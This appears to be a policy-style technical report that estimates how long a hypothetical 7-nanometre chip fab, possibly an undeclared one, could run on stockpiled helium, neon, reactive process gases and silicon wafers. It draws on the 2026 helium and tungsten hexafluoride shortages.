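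The reference fab's ten lasers would use somewhere between 280 and 2,240 cubic metres of neon a year, at most a twenty-fifth of the volume of helium the fab uses. The low figure comes from Cacouris and Rausa, who expected changes by their company, Cymer, to save more than 70 million litres of neon a year across some 2,500 lasers, or 28,000 litres for each. The main change cut use by half, which suggests that a laser still uses about 28,000 litres a year. The high figure combines their statement that chipmaking takes more than 70 percent of the world's neon with Goodin's estimate that the world produces 800 million litres a year. If 70 percent of that went to Cymer's 2,500 lasers alone, each would use 224,000 litres. That must be too high, since other companies also make lasers and fabs have installed many more since 2015.

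### Keeping helium in a tank, a cylinder or a cave

Gas companies ship most helium over long distances as a liquid, because it takes up about a seven-hundredth of the space. Helium boils at −269 °C, and no insulation keeps out all the heat. Linde Engineering's *Helium Solutions* describes a tank of about 41,000 litres, mounted in a 40-foot container frame, that holds liquid helium for more than 48 days. Smaller vessels range from 30 to 500 litres, according to the safety leaflet *safety gram 22 HELIUM* (2020).

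The 48 days are how long the tank can stay sealed without losing helium. During that time, heat leaks in and raises the pressure until it reaches the tank's limit of 5.7 bar. After that, a valve has to let some gas out to keep the pressure down. A rough heat calculation from Linde Engineering's figures gives a loss of around 1 percent of the contents a day, so a full, untouched tank would be nearly empty about five months after filling.

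One tank, 90 percent full, contains about 27,000 cubic metres of helium measured as a gas. Three tanks would hold a year's supply for the reference fab, but much of it would escape before the fab could use it. The operator could catch the escaping gas and compress it into cylinders, or cool it back into a liquid, as some laboratories do. Liquid storage would then last as long as the refrigeration plant works, and if the plant broke down, the operator would have several weeks to repair it.

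Compressed helium needs no cooling and keeps for years if the valves are tight, but it takes many cylinders to store. Air Products' *ISO Containers* lists cylinders from 10 to 50 litres, and a 50-litre cylinder filled to 200 bar holds only about 9 cubic metres of gas. The reference fab's 60,000 cubic metres would fill some 6,700 of them. Packed together upright, they would cover roughly 400 square metres of floor, the size of a fair-sized warehouse. A year's photoresist would fit in one refrigerated container.

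Underground storage holds far more, but it requires a cavern or rock formation tight enough to contain such a light gas. Goodin counts three sites in Texas that store helium in caverns, and another, in Beaumont, came into use in 2025. The US government no longer has its own reserve. It finished selling the federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024, according to St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026). China is moving to build a reserve, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (June 2026). A cavern would be far too large for one small fab, but a state with a national reserve could supply the fab from it.

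The reference fab could afford its helium, which would cost $720,000 a year at the 2025 base price of about $12 a cubic metre.

### What recycling adds

Recycling extends the supply of these gases more than that of almost any other input, because the fab doesn't consume them chemically. In the endurance formula, a recovery rate r makes the stock last 1/(1 − r) times as long. The stock lasts five times as long at 80 percent recovery and ten times as long at 90 percent, so small differences between good systems matter a lot.

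Hutcheson (2026) says in the industry newsletter *The Chip Insider* that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. Most fabs probably recover much less. Samsung's *Circular Economy* describes the company's equipment for capturing, purifying and reusing exhaust helium as the industry's first, and by 2025 Samsung had installed it on only one production line. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless TSMC's figure covers only the helium that its collection pipes reach. Samsung's single line saves about 4.7 tonnes of helium a year (about 27,700 cubic metres), nearly half of the reference fab's assumed use. Goodin writes that large users in the United States seldom recycle helium, although closed-loop systems are becoming more common.

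SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, announced a neon recovery rate of 72.7 percent in April 2024 and planned to reach 77. It collects its lasers' exhaust in a tank, and its partner TEMC separates and purifies the neon. At 72.7 percent, a stock lasts 3.7 times as long as it would without recycling. A fab can also buy recycling equipment, such as the system that EFC Gases & Advanced Materials (2023) launched, which Cymer had approved for use with its lasers.

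The table gives a year's supply for the reference fab.

| | Helium | Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Use per wafer | 500 litres | 2–19 litres |
| Use per year | 60,000 m³ | 280–2,240 m³ |
| 50-litre cylinders, no recycling | 6,700 | 30–250 |
| Recovery rate achieved | 80–90% (TSMC) | 73% (SK hynix) |
| 50-litre cylinders, with recycling | 670–1,300 | 10–70 |

Even at the highest estimate, the neon would fit in a large room, and a state could store ten years' supply without much trouble. Helium is harder to store. If the fab needs four times as much as assumed and recycles none of it, a year's supply would fill 27,000 cylinders. Recovering helium at TSMC's rates would reduce that to between 2,700 and 5,300.

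### The helium shortage of 2026

The war with Iran tested how chipmakers cope with losing a large part of the world's helium supply. On 2 March 2026, drone strikes stopped production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex. Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock* reports that this removed about 30 percent of world supply, and that two days later QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which released it from its contracts. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. About 200 of the special containers for liquid helium were stuck nearby, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*.

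East Asian chipmakers were the most exposed. South Korea had bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan had bought nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports there, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Firstpost, an Indian news site, puts Taiwan's Qatari share at only about 30 percent. The two figures conflict if they measure the same thing, and Hsiao's looks better founded because it comes with a trend.

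Estimates of how much helium chipmakers held when the strikes came also vary.

| Holder | Reported stock | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers in general | About six weeks at most | Tom's Hardware, quoting a consultant |
| TSMC | More than two months | TrendForce, from a Taiwanese newspaper |
| Winbond (Taiwanese memory maker) | Three to six months of critical gases and materials | TrendForce, from the same newspaper |
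| Samsung and SK hynix | Four to six months | Firstpost, quoting suppliers |

Six weeks is close to how long a tank keeps liquid helium without loss, so the consultant may have meant tanks on site. The longer figures may include gas in cylinders or at suppliers' depots. Later in the crisis, South Korean officials said the government had secured roughly four months' worth of semiconductor-grade helium, according to TrendForce.

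There is no sign that any fab stopped. Ten weeks in, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. He had predicted this in March, so he had some stake in the finding, but later reports agree with it. In early November, eight months after the strikes, the chemist Sophia Hayes said she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). The shortage had not ended by October, when CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described a supply chain in crisis.

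The Korean companies could almost have kept their fabs running by drawing down their stocks. If they lost 64.7 percent of their deliveries and the rest kept coming, four months' stock would have lasted about six months, until early September, and six months' stock until December. If TSMC bought its helium where the rest of Taiwan did, it lost 88 percent of its deliveries, and two months' stock would have lasted about ten weeks. It must then have found new supplies by about the middle of May, unless it held much more than two months' worth.

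New supplies arrived, and by July the United States was the largest source of noble gases, including helium, for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK hynix signed more long-term contracts with the gas companies Linde and Air Products and accepted higher prices. Some suppliers rationed helium, including one of the three that supply the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, according to Marketplace. Samsung was also trying to roll out its recycling system faster, but nobody has reported how much helium the extra recycling saved during the crisis.

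Buyers who couldn't afford the higher prices were probably the ones who went without helium. TrendForce's *Iran Conflict Reportedly Drives 50%+ Helium Spot Price Surge* (2026) reports that the spot price had risen by more than half by late March, and analysts quoted by Firstpost thought it might reach $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, about six times the 2025 base price. At that price, half a cubic metre of helium would add only $36 to the cost of a wafer, and a finished wafer of advanced chips sells for thousands. GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to cost it about half a percentage point of margin each quarter. Balloon sellers and laboratories can't pay higher prices as easily. In the United States, lifting gas takes as much helium as semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres put together, so chipmakers could get plenty by outbidding its buyers.

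In earlier helium shortages, chipmakers slowed production to save the gas because they found it difficult to store for long, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *IDTechEx looks at sustainable helium use*.

Russia imposed temporary controls on helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, reads the Chinese ban as a sign that Beijing expected supply problems to last. Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, thought the ban might prove that warning right. The ban can't have removed much helium from the world market, because China produces only about 3 million cubic metres a year, under 2 percent of world output. In late August China was still importing heavily and looking for more, according to Li (2026), in *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises,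 import risks persist*.

### Neon in 2015 and 2022

The neon market has had two shocks, both connected with Ukraine. A handful of companies there made more than half of the world's neon, according to KED Global, a Korean business news site.

The 2015 neon shortage is the better documented. Cacouris and Rausa report that prices rose to as much as 20 times their historical level and that suppliers planned to cut deliveries by at least 15 percent. Japan's gas suppliers expected to run out by the end of August. Cymer changed how its lasers used gas and within several weeks had cut consumption by about 30 percent, with some loss of efficiency. Its engineers then tested new control software on more than 40 machines in a dozen fabs and confirmed that the lasers ran well on half the neon. Testing such a change would normally have taken six to nine months. Cymer offered the software to all customers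 in early September, by which time suppliers had started delivering again.

What seems to be a year's supply of neon may last considerably longer, because lasers can run on less gas than their makers normally recommend, which lowers u, the amount used per wafer. A hidden fab probably couldn't expect another saving as large as Cymer's, since newer lasers already include it.

*Neon gas supply chain resilience from lasers to EUV lithography*, a gas vendor's blog, says Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine caused a severe neon shortage and price spike. American users seem to have got through it. According to Goodin's figures, their neon consumption rose from 180 million litres in 2021 to 190 million in 2022 and 210 million in 2023, while imports rose from 60 to 75 and then 95 million. Supply from Russia and Ukraine was still limited in 2025, so other producers had evidently filled the gap. Air separation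 plants elsewhere can collect crude neon, and the vendor's blog says companies have been building the extra equipment needed to purify it.

### When there is no other seller

In both crises chipmakers lost one group of suppliers and bought from another. TSMC could turn to American helium, and American neon users could import more from elsewhere. An undeclared fab may avoid doing that, because a new customer asking for semiconductor-grade helium during a shortage would attract attention. The crises therefore show how commercial fabs survive a partial cut, but they are little help in estimating how long a fab could run with no deliveries.

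A fab that began a complete cutoff with an ordinary commercial supply of helium would have enough for six weeks to six months. If each wafer takes three months to process, six weeks would not be enough to finish a single new one. A state that had stockpiled 6,700 cylinders, a year's supply without recycling, could make them last five years by recovering 80 percent of the helium, provided the compressors and purifiers kept working.

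Some states would hardly need stored cylinders. Although China imports about 85 percent of its helium, as estimated by the Oregon Group, an investment research site, it could supply the reference fab from its own wells if the government were willing to leave other users short. The fab's 60,000 cubic metres a year are only 2 percent of what those wells produce, or 8 percent if the fab uses four times as much. Neon would be even easier to supply, since Korean chipmakers already buy some of theirs from China. A state without helium-bearing gas fields would have to rely on its stockpile of helium.

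## Reactive process gases: stable, unstable and dangerous to store

Helium keeps indefinitely, but a fab buys most of its other gases because they react, and some begin to react in the cylinder. Most of these reactive gases still last two or three years. The clearest exception is diborane, a boron source that breaks down on its own and usually has a shelf life of six months.

### How long the gases keep

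*What Is the Shelf Life of Electronic Specialty Gases?* (2005), a review of shelf-life studies, found that almost all ultrapure gases last at least two to three years in a well-prepared cylinder. Preparation includes passivation, a treatment that stops the cylinder's inner wall from reacting with the gas. A worn valve can also contaminate the gas.

Suppliers' nominal shelf lives are mostly in the same range.

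| Gas | What the fab does with it | Nominal shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| Hexafluoroethane, methyl fluoride | Etches | 36 months |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | Cleans deposition chambers | 24–36 months |
| Chlorine, hydrogen bromide, boron trichloride | Etches | 24 months |
| Hydrogen chloride | Cleans chambers and silicon surfaces | 24 months |
| Dichlorosilane, ammonia | Deposits silicon and silicon nitride | 24 months |
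| Boron trifluoride | Implants boron | 24 months |
| Hexafluorobutadiene | Etches deep, narrow holes | 12 months |
| Disilane, germane | Grows silicon and silicon-germanium | 12 months |
| Diborane, diluted | Adds boron to silicon | 6 months |

Some of these periods have little to do with chemistry. Hydrogen also gets 12 months, although it doesn't decompose in storage. SEMI's *Specification for the Shelf Life of a Specialty Gas* (2018) and the Chinese national standard *GB/T 26571-2011* (2011) both recommend minimum periods, so a gas that meets either standard may last much longer than the minimum. The Chinese standard covers only quality, not any danger from keeping a cylinder too long.

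Research laboratories often ignore suppliers' expiry dates. In *BCL3 question*, an exchange on a mailing list for people who run such laboratories, one participant worked out that obeying a supplier's limits would mean throwing away almost all of the laboratory's gases. The laboratory planned to keep using them, except for diborane, which had clogged the injectors of a deposition tool. A 7-nanometre fab needs purer gas than a research laboratory, so its operator would have to test old cylinders before using them. But most gases probably remain usable well past the date on the label.

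### What goes wrong in the cylinder

Nitrogen trifluoride is stable at room temperature because it takes a plasma or strong heat to free its fluorine atoms from the nitrogen. In a cleaning step, the freed fluorine turns the silicon film on the chamber walls into a gas, which the pumps remove. Hexafluoroethane also keeps well because its carbon–fluorine bonds are strong. Hexafluorobutadiene, another fluorocarbon, has a shorter shelf life, possibly because its double bonds let its molecules react with one another.

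Tungsten hexafluoride, which the fab uses to deposit tungsten, is stable when dry but reacts with any moisture left in the cylinder:

WF₆ + 3 H₂O → WO₃ + 6 HF

One gram of water destroys about 5.5 grams of tungsten hexafluoride. The reaction leaves solid tungsten oxide, which can end up on wafers as particles, and 2.2 grams of hydrogen fluoride, which corrodes metal. Tungsten hexafluoride boils at 17 °C, so under slight pressure in a cylinder most of it is liquid. According to Semiconductor Digest, the liquid readily attacks the chromium in stainless steel. Stainless steel pipes can carry the gas, but the cylinder must be made of another material.

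Dry hydrogen chloride does little harm to steel, but with traces of water it forms hydrochloric acid, which corrodes the steel and contaminates the gas with iron. The fluorine in the gas mixtures for the scanners' lasers reacts with the cylinder wall, and the mixtures contain so little fluorine that even a small loss changes their composition. Whether these gases are still usable depends more on how carefully the supplier dried and passivated the cylinder than on how long they have been stored.

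Diborane slowly breaks down at room temperature, even without water or a reactive cylinder wall. SMC Automation's *Diborane gas regulator best practices*, a guide from a maker of gas equipment, describes how it turns into hydrogen and heavier boron compounds. One of these, decaborane, is a solid that can evaporate, travel out of the cylinder and settle in the pressure regulator. The deposits block equipment, and the gas contains less boron than the fab's operators expect.

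Dilution and cold both slow the decomposition. Diborane decomposes at a rate proportional to its partial pressure (its share of the total pressure) raised to the power 1.5, so the fraction lost each month is proportional to the square root of the partial pressure. A 1 percent mixture therefore loses its diborane about 3.2 times more slowly than a 10 percent mixture at the same total pressure. A 10 percent mixture can drift out of specification within several months, while a much weaker one may last a year. However, a fab using a 1 percent mixture needs room to store ten times as much gas for the same amount of diborane.

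Some production sites keep diborane at 4 °C. If the reaction slows by half for every 10 degrees of cooling, the rule of thumb used above for resist, six months at 20 °C becomes about 18 months at 4 °C. Pure diborane is even less stable, and American suppliers ship it on dry ice for delivery within ten days.

Germane can also break down by itself, into germanium and hydrogen, but at room temperature it does so far more slowly than diborane.

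### Precursors for atomic layer deposition

Atomic layer deposition builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time by exposing the wafer to two chemicals in turn. A 7-nanometre process uses it for the thin insulator in each transistor and for some of the films in multiple patterning. Many of the precursors, the chemicals that supply the film's atoms, are liquids that the tool vaporises. Most react with moisture, and some also decompose slowly. There seem to be no public measurements of how long these precursors keep. Some metals have more durable precursors, such as hafnium tetrachloride, a solid that is stable if kept dry.

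The fab needs little of these precursors. A 2-nanometre film of hafnium oxide on a 300 mm wafer weighs 1.4 milligrams and takes about 3 milligrams of precursor to make. Even if only 1 percent of the precursor ends up on the wafer, the reference fab uses less than 40 kilograms a year. Multiple patterning takes more. Twenty silicon dioxide films per wafer, each 20 nanometres thick, would need about two tonnes of precursor a year if the same share were wasted. Either amount fits in a small store, so the only likely limit is how long the precursors keep, which is one of the larger gaps in the evidence.

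### What it takes to store them safely

Many of these gases can kill people in the storage area. Silane, a common source of silicon, usually catches fire on contact with air, and arsine, a source of arsenic, is lethal at very low concentrations. NOAA's *Diborane*, a US government data sheet, gives diborane the highest rating, 4, for both toxicity and flammability, and lists it as reacting violently with water.

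A fab keeps a cylinder of such a gas in a steel cabinet while it is in use. A fan draws air through the cabinet so that leaked gas goes into the exhaust instead of the room, and a gas detector closes the cylinder's valve if it detects a leak. Scrubbers burn, wash out or absorb any toxic gas in the exhaust before it is released outdoors. Reserve cylinders also need ventilation and detectors, and the operator must keep gases that feed a fire, such as nitrogen trifluoride, away from those that burn. American workplace rules require oxygen and fuel-gas cylinders to be kept 20 feet (6 metres) apart or separated by a fire-resistant barrier.

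Limits on quantity are usually thresholds above which extra safety duties apply. Under the US process safety standard, a company must analyse the hazards and plan for emergencies once a process holds 100 pounds (45 kg) of diborane or arsine, or 5,000 pounds (2.3 tonnes) of nitrogen trifluoride. Local fire codes often set tighter limits for each building. A government could exempt a secret fab from these rules, but the risk of an accident would remain.

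Even a stable gas can cause a fire. On 7 August 2025, a fire killed one worker and injured another at a plant in Shibukawa belonging to Kanto Denka, a Japanese gas maker. According to the company's explanation, summarised in FilingReader's *Kanto Denka Kogyo details fire cause, eyes September restart for some production* (2025), someone had operated a valve by hand, and pressurised nitrogen trifluoride rushed into an attached pipe and heated up. The hot gas set fire to the resin parts of a valve, and the pipe burst.

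Residue in apparently empty diborane cylinders can react with air or water and build up dangerous pressure, according to *Hazards Associated with the Decontamination, Disposal, or Requalification of Cylinders* (2011), a bulletin from CGA, an American gas industry association. A fab that kept diborane past its expiry date would therefore need a safe way to handle the cylinders as well as the gas.

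### A year's supply for the reference fab

Public figures for gas use per wafer are hard to find, so the amounts here are rough. *Tungsten Hexafluoride* (Global Semi Research, 2026), an investor newsletter, puts world demand for that gas at 9,000 to 10,000 tonnes in 2025. The world's 300 mm fabs can process roughly 9 million wafers a month, which makes the average about 90 grams per wafer, ignoring smaller wafers.

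That average is almost certainly too high for the reference fab. Flash memory accounts for much of the demand, because a flash chip with 200 stacked layers needs about 200 rounds of tungsten deposition, according to TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026). AI processors have far fewer tungsten layers. A tungsten film 200 nanometres thick weighs 0.27 grams and takes 0.44 grams of WF₆ to deposit, or 2.2 grams if the tool wastes four-fifths of the gas. With that waste, five such films would take 11 grams.

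The figure of 400 grams of nitrogen trifluoride per wafer is a guess. Ten litres of a mixture containing just under 5 percent diborane is probably more than a wafer needs. Matheson, an American gas supplier, puts 208 cubic feet (5.9 cubic metres) of such a mixture in a 43.8-litre cylinder.

| | Nitrogen trifluoride | Tungsten hexafluoride | Diborane mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use per wafer | 400 g | 11–90 g | 10 litres |
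| Use per year | 48 tonnes | 1.3–11 tonnes | 1,200 m³ |
| Assumed contents of a cylinder | 20 kg | 100 kg | 5.9 m³ |
| Cylinders for a year | 2,400 | 13–110 | about 200 |

Nitrogen trifluoride would take up the most room. Even if the guess is too low by half, a year's supply would fill fewer cylinders than the fab's helium would without recycling. The fab can't recycle these gases as it can helium, because they break down in use. The diborane cylinders would hold about 70 kilograms of pure diborane in total, which would exceed the American threshold if the operator kept them together.

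### The tungsten hexafluoride shortage of 2026

Before the Shibukawa fire, the consultancy TECHCET had already forecast in *Supply Tightening Expected for Specialty Electronic Gases* (2022) that demand could strain supplies of nitrogen trifluoride and tungsten hexafluoride by 2025 or 2026. The fire damaged a nitrogen trifluoride line and, according to Global Semi Research, also disrupted tungsten hexafluoride production.

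The fire alone did not stop chipmakers. Claims Journal's *Japan Gas Plant Fire Spurs Fears of Chip Supply Chain Disruption* (2025) reports that Kanto Denka makes 90 percent of the nitrogen trifluoride produced in Japan, but that the memory maker Kioxia expected no immediate effect because it had stock and other suppliers.

A dispute over tungsten metal turned a tight market into a crisis. China controls more than 80 percent of the world's tungsten supply, and Japan mines almost none. Beijing put tungsten items on its export control list in February 2025 and added restrictions aimed at Japan in January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) reports that by April, Japan's tungsten imports from China were half their 2025 monthly average. South Korea's supplies continued, which *Targeted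 cut* (Heinlein, 2026) takes as evidence that Beijing was pressuring Tokyo in particular. In June, Beijing turned down an American request to restore exports to Japan.

Japan's two main producers of tungsten hexafluoride, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, could not make the gas without tungsten powder. In April they warned customers, including Samsung and the Korean chipmaker DB HiTek, that supplies might be interrupted. The two companies' own stocks were expected to last only until May or June, a supply of two or three months that doesn't include what chipmakers held. *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026) also describes industry inventories as low, but no chipmaker seems to have published a figure for its own stocks.

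Korean and Japanese suppliers had already raised their prices by 70 to 90 percent early in the year, according to TrendForce's *Peric Special Gases Drives China’s Tungsten Gas Push Amid Memory Boom* (2026). By June, the 99.999 percent pure grade cost over 1,700 yuan ($251) a kilogram, three times the price a year earlier, Ma found. Global Semi Research reports that the price of electronic-grade gas has risen fivefold since January.

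Reports differ on what happened to the Japanese plants. Global Semi Research and Heinlein both say that Kanto Denka and Central Glass were ending production on 1 July. TrendForce called the exit "rumored" in June, and Liang (2026), in *AI memory boom turns WF6 squeeze into an opening for CXMT*, described planned "production adjustments or exits". On 13 July, Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, noted that the gas was still available despite the reported exits.

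The size of the gap is also uncertain. Global Semi Research says supply fell short by about a quarter of world demand, but its own figures give a shortfall of roughly 11 percent. Nominal capacity of 12,000 tonnes, minus 2,200 tonnes for the two Japanese companies, leaves 9,800 tonnes against forecast demand of just over 11,000. The real gap could be larger, since plants rarely run at full capacity. TrendForce puts actual world output at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes.

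Chipmakers turned to Chinese suppliers. TrendForce reports that one of these suppliers, CSSC Sci-Tech, already sold to TSMC, Samsung and SMIC. These three could order more from it without waiting the 18 to 24 months needed to build and qualify a wholly new source. But SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026) puts China's exports at only about 64 tonnes for the two months, with none to Japan in February. Replacing all the Japanese gas would take about 180 tonnes a month on top of existing exports, nearly six times the January-February rate.

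Price was not much of an obstacle, since tungsten hexafluoride accounts for less than 1 percent of the cost of making a memory chip. There is also no sign that a fab stopped for lack of the gas. In April, TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026) had warned of sharp falls in memory production once stocks ran out. The market was still under strain on 8 September, when Liu (2026), in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*, described surging demand from new memory fabs.

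A hidden fab could not place extra orders as Samsung could, but it would need far less gas. Even 11 tonnes a year is about a quarter of a percent of China's annual capacity of 4,500 tonnes. It is less certain that the gas would be good enough. TrendForce reported in April that Chinese gas for 7-nanometre-class chips was still being validated. That is hard to reconcile with TSMC buying from CSSC Sci-Tech, unless TSMC used the gas for older processes.

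For a country in Japan's position, a domestic gas plant would be little help without a stock of tungsten. The metal is easy to store. Eleven tonnes of the gas contain less than seven tonnes of tungsten, which would take up about a third of a cubic metre as solid metal. An estimate of how long such a country could keep a fab running should therefore count its tungsten as well as its filled gas cylinders.

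### What the dichlorosilane dispute says about home production

China's dispute with Japan over dichlorosilane, a source of silicon for thin films, gives a rough idea of which gases China can make itself. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that from 8 September 2026, Chinese importers of the Japanese product had to pay customs deposits of up to 99.2 percent. Beijing says the exporters covered, including Shin-Etsu Chemical and Denal Silane, sold at unfairly low prices and harmed Chinese producers. Japan protested, and Beijing has yet to make a final ruling.

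An anti-dumping case requires a domestic industry to protect, and a government is unlikely to double the price of something its chipmakers need unless it believes they can cope. China also has the raw materials. Dichlorosilane contains only silicon, hydrogen and chlorine, and the factories that purify silicon for solar panels handle closely related compounds in very large quantities.

But this is weaker evidence than it looks. The deposits make imports more expensive but don't ban them, so a Chinese fab that needs Japanese quality can still buy it. Japan leads in the ultrapure dichlorosilane that chipmakers use. Beijing also had political reasons to hurt Japanese exporters, whether or not its own fabs were ready to do without them. China can probably make dichlorosilane good enough for many chips, but it is unclear whether it can make enough at the purity a 7-nanometre process needs.

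A country with a large chemical industry can make ammonia, chlorine and hydrogen chloride, and the remaining difficulty is purifying them and filling clean cylinders. China has a further advantage in fluorine compounds. Global Semi Research reports that prices of some fluorocarbon etching gases have doubled or tripled since China restricted exports. A country without these industries would have to stockpile all of these gases.

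### Which gas fails first

Of the reactive gases, diborane would expire first. Its nominal shelf life, L, is 6 months, but a reasonable guess is that it would stay usable for 18 months at 4 °C if the operator checked its concentration and cleared deposits from the equipment. Photoresist stays usable for about 12 months, so the fab would probably have to stop because of expired photoresist before refrigerated diborane became a problem. If the diborane were stored at room temperature, both could become unusable at about the same time.

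Boron trifluoride could replace some of the fab's diborane. It lasts longer in storage and can supply the boron for ion implantation, but advanced transistors also contain silicon-germanium that is doped with boron as it grows, and diborane is the usual source for that step. A state with a capable chemical industry could instead make fresh diborane, since 70 kilograms a year is a small amount and boron is cheap.

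Germane, disilane and hexafluorobutadiene come next, with a nominal shelf life of 12 months. They should stay usable for two to three years if they follow the general pattern in the 2005 review, but the review allows for exceptions, and germane is the most likely one.

Which gas runs out first depends on what the operator bought. A fab that began with ordinary commercial stocks might run short of tungsten hexafluoride within a few months, if its reserves were as small as the Japanese suppliers' were in April 2026. A fab that had prepared would more likely run short of nitrogen trifluoride, because a year's supply fills thousands of cylinders, while a year's supply of tungsten hexafluoride fills about a hundred at most.

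## Silicon wafers: compact and long-lasting if kept sealed

Unlike diborane, a blank silicon wafer doesn't break down on its own. Only its surface changes in storage, and the fab can reverse most of those changes by cleaning the wafer. A sealed wafer should therefore stay usable for years, though there are few published measurements.

Fabs buy two main kinds of silicon wafer. A polished wafer is a slice of a single crystal with a mirror finish. An epitaxial wafer has an extra layer of crystal, usually a few micrometres thick, which the wafer maker grows on top to reduce surface defects. Makers of advanced logic chips, including AI processors, mostly use epitaxial wafers.

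### What happens to the surface

Silicon reacts with oxygen and moisture in the air to form a thin layer of silicon dioxide. The instrument maker Rudolph Technologies measured the layer's growth over a year, according to Semiconductor Digest's *H2O2 cleaning stabilizes reference wafers* (1998). Its engineers etched a wafer down to bare silicon and found an oxide layer 1.2 nanometres thick immediately afterwards. Six months later the layer was about 1.7 nanometres thick, and it then grew about 0.02 nanometres a month. Kuhakongkiat also found that the oxide thickens with storage time, on wafers of two crystal orientations.

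At that rate, the film would be about 2.8 nanometres thick after five years. The extra 1.6 nanometres of oxide would use up 0.7 nanometres of silicon, from a wafer 775,000 nanometres thick. Stockpiled wafers would probably oxidise even less, because oxide tends to grow more slowly as it thickens, and darkness and dry nitrogen slow it further.

Contamination is a bigger worry. Organic vapours from plastic boxes, gaskets and the air settle on the silicon. If any residue remains when the fab grows a transistor's insulating layer, that layer can fail sooner in use. Traces of acid and ammonia in the air can also combine into salts on the surface.

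Some of these deposits gather into specks that scatter light, so a wafer packed clear can look hazy months later. *Control of Time-Dependent Contamination during Bonding of Semiconductor and Optical Substrates* (2008) attributes this haze to organic vapours interacting with moisture on the silicon. A good box doesn't always prevent this haze. *VOC induced particle generation during wafer transportation and its solution* (2010) describes particles that formed on 300 mm wafers inside closed shipping boxes.

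Filling the box with dry nitrogen keeps out moisture and oxygen. Pumping it down to a vacuum can worsen contamination, because vapours from the plastic then make up more of the remaining gas.

### How long suppliers say wafers keep

The largest wafer makers don't seem to publish a storage period for blank wafers, but Wafer World, a smaller American vendor, does. Its *Factors That Could Make Stored Wafers Ineffective* (2022) says that wafers have no expiry date but should perform as well as new ones after 18 months under controlled conditions. Another of its posts recommends using them within 18 months because the surface deteriorates significantly after that. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, and the advice may be meant for customers who use wafers straight from the box.

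Blank wafers should last at least as long as finished wafers in the same packaging. Finished wafers have metal contacts that corrode, and the harsh chemicals used to clean bare silicon would destroy them. Chipmakers' storage limits for finished wafers therefore give a rough minimum for blank ones. Infineon, a German chipmaker, allows 36 months in a sealed bag purged with nitrogen. *CSN-20* (2005), a note from the American memory maker Micron, allows only six months in ordinary shipping boxes.

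### What cleaning can and cannot repair

A fab cleans its wafers before the first furnace step anyway. A mixture of ammonia and hydrogen peroxide removes organic films and particles, dilute hydrofluoric acid dissolves the oxide, and hydrochloric acid with peroxide removes metals. In the Rudolph study, hydrogen peroxide alone returned the wafer to a repeatable state. Peroxide doesn't dissolve oxide, so part of the film that had built up was probably organic contamination.

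Cleaning can't repair scratches or pits, or remove metals such as copper once they have diffused into the crystal. Wafers that had picked up a silicone-like film from a box's gasket came out of a standard clean covered in particles, and engineers had to develop a special method to clean them. The fab could repolish a damaged polished wafer, but repolishing an epitaxial wafer would remove some or all of the layer that makes it valuable.

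The operator can find bad wafers before spending three months processing them, because a laser scanner can count particles and measure haze without harming the wafer. If a tenth of the old stock failed inspection, stockpiling 11 percent more wafers would make up for the loss.

For blank wafers, 18 months is a reasonable nominal value for L, but five years is a reasonable guess at their usable life if the boxes stay sealed and the fab cleans and inspects each wafer. There seems to be no public test of a 7-nanometre process on wafers that old.

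### A year's supply for the reference fab

A 300 mm wafer is 0.775 mm thick and has a volume of 54.8 cubic centimetres. Silicon weighs 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, so each wafer weighs about 128 grams. A year's supply for the reference fab, 120,000 wafers, weighs about 15 tonnes and would fill less than 7 cubic metres if stacked without gaps.

The boxes take up far more room than the silicon. At 25 wafers to a box, a year's supply fills 4,800 boxes. If each wrapped box measures 45 by 40 cm and is 40 cm high, the boxes occupy about 350 cubic metres, or five large shipping containers. Stacked five high, they cover about 170 square metres, and perhaps twice that with aisles. By comparison, a year's supply of helium without recycling would need about 400 square metres, even with the cylinders packed together.

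Wafers are cheap compared with the chips the fab makes from them. SEMI (2026) reports that the industry shipped 12,973 million square inches of wafers in 2025 for $11.4 billion, or about $96 for the area of a 300 mm wafer. At that price, the reference fab's annual supply costs under $12 million. Wafers for advanced chips cost more than average, but even at three times the price, a year's supply would cost $35 million.

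### Test wafers and reclaim

A fab also uses wafers that never become chips. Monitor wafers go through a tool so that engineers can measure the film it deposits or count the particles it adds. Dummy wafers fill the empty slots in a furnace to keep conditions even for the other wafers. Monitor and dummy wafers can be lower grade, and a fab can reuse many of them. UniversityWafer's *Are Test Grade Silicon Wafers Good for My Research?* quotes a customer who planned to run the same dummy wafers through a deposition tool for up to six months, as long as the film on them didn't flake.

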